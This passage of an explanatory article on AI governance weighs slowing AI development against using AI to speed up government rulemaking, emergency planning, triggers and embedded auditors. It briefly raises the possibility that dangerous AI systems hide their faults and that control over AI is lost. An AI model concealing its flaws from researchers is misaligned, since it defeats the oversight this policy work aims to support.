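| Computing power stays limited | Unused computing power builds up |
| AI's main benefits can wait | Many people would die while waiting for them |

Kokotajlo expects safety researchers to make good use of extra time. Dangerous AI systems might hide their faults, and researchers might have to stop several times and retrain a model with a different design. He thinks three months would be far too short and even ten years might not be enough for human researchers alone. A slowdown with no funded research programme or planned legislation would be much harder to justify.

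### If AI speeds up part of the process

Faster institutions would be useful whether or not countries agreed to slow down. Governments could speed up their work by using AI. Chan and colleagues recommend finding safe ways to do this, and Lizka Vaintrob argued in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that the American government was falling behind private companies in adopting AI. A government that cannot use advanced AI may struggle to respond to threats from it. Steady adoption would also be safer than rushing to buy unfamiliar systems during a crisis, though Vaintrob warned that careless adoption could leave officials dependent on unreliable or manipulated AI.

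AI could search for evidence, estimate a rule's costs, draft its text and sort thousands of public comments. But it would not speed up every step, and the slow steps limit the total gain. If AI makes a share p of a process s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If the steps that take up 60% of a process's time become ten times as fast and the rest do not change, the process takes 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its old time, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did those steps instantly, the process would be only 2.5 times as fast.

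| Original time | 60% becomes ten times as fast | 60% becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 6.4 days | 5.6 days |
| 18 months | 8.3 months | 7.2 months |
| Five years | 27.6 months | 24 months |

In the example with a 12.5-month window, this would allow a law that normally takes 18 months to pass four months before the window closes, but a rule that normally takes five years would still be more than a year late. To finish the five-year rule within the window, AI would have to make about 88% of the process ten times as fast.

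Sixty percent is plausible for some American rules. In most cases GAO studied, agencies spent at least half their time preparing a proposal, and much of that work is research and writing. The share would be lower for a treaty, which countries delay mainly because they disagree. AI could also create new work, since companies could use it to send regulators longer comments and file more lawsuits.

### Plans, triggers and auditors

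Preparing in advance can save more time than drafting faster, because officials can finish whole steps before an emergency. Chan and colleagues recommend standing plans for crises such as mass unemployment, international conflict and a loss of control over AI. They also suggest war games to test how governments would act during an intelligence explosion. Officials might learn from an exercise, for example, that nobody has legal authority to order a data centre to stop operating.

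Some proposals would let governments slow AI research quickly if they had to. Officials could agree with data-centre operators on how to pause particular research jobs without switching off hospitals' or banks' computers. They could also limit how much AI capability may rise in a given period unless a company meets stated safety conditions. The limit would give officials time to examine each new model before companies built the next one.

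A rule can also take effect automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposes an index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on companies' equity, building on an idea of Altman's from 2021. The revenue would replace income lost by workers and the government. Legislators could agree on the tax now, while nobody knows who will gain most from AI, instead of arguing about it during a crisis.

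An automatic trigger removes most of the delay in deciding to act, but collecting data still takes time. If a law imposed a tax once an index had stayed above a threshold for three months, and statisticians published the index a month late, the tax would start at least four months after the problem appeared. Requiring more months above the threshold would reduce false alarms but slow the response.

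Embedded auditors could help institutions recognise problems sooner. Chan and colleagues suggest placing outside experts within some AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. Auditors could see research speeding up before the company released a new model or published a report. They would need the power to warn the government directly. They might also become too sympathetic to the people they worked beside. Regulators can reduce that risk by moving auditors between companies, but the auditors would need time to learn how each new company works.

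### What haste can damage

Many slow steps have a purpose. Public consultation lets people point out effects that officials missed, and courts protect people from unlawful decisions. An AI system can summarise 10,000 comments in minutes, but officials still have to decide whose interests matter more, and if they simply approve a summary, they may be consulting the AI instead of the public.

Governments can keep these protections by changing when they apply. They could consult on an emergency plan years before using it, or let a temporary measure start at once while a court reviews it. Judges and officials would still need time to think, so this works best for decisions that governments can reverse, such as pausing a training run. It is less suitable for permanently closing a company or attacking a foreign data centre.

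People who hold emergency powers can also use them for their own benefit. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed power to slow research at every company except a favoured one. Advanced AI increases this danger because leaders who can replace officials with AI need fewer people to cooperate with an unlawful order. The paper recommends AI systems that follow the law, tools that help branches of government check one another, and public access to AI that can uncover abuses. Legislators could add expiry dates to emergency powers and require a vote to extend them, though a government that controlled the most capable AI might ignore these limits.

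Rules written in advance may not fit the crisis that arrives. A limit based on computing power would miss a dangerous model that needed little of it, and companies would have a reason to stay just below any published threshold. Broad powers are more flexible, as the American bank rescue of 2008 showed, but they are easier to abuse. One compromise is to write several narrow measures and review them every year, so that officials can choose among prepared options instead of inventing a new one.

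International agreements could also rely less on a single treaty. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Hundreds of officials would stay in constant contact and adjust the arrangements as AI changed. This could avoid years of renegotiation, but it would give legislatures and the public fewer chances to examine what their governments had agreed to.

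### Using both

Slowing AI while speeding up institutions can work even when neither would be enough alone. In the 12.5-month example, two extra years would lengthen the response window to 36.5 months, which is still too short for a rule that takes five years to put in place. Doing 60% of the work ten times as fast would cut those five years to 27.6 months, which is still longer than the original window. With both changes, the rule would take effect almost nine months before the window closed.

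Slowing growth and speeding up institutions also depend on each other politically. Governments would need emergency powers and working inspections before they could enforce a sudden slowdown, and an agreed slowdown would give them time to build those institutions with proper consultation. If governments waited for an intelligence explosion before starting on either, they would spend the first months available for a response on work they could have done beforehand.
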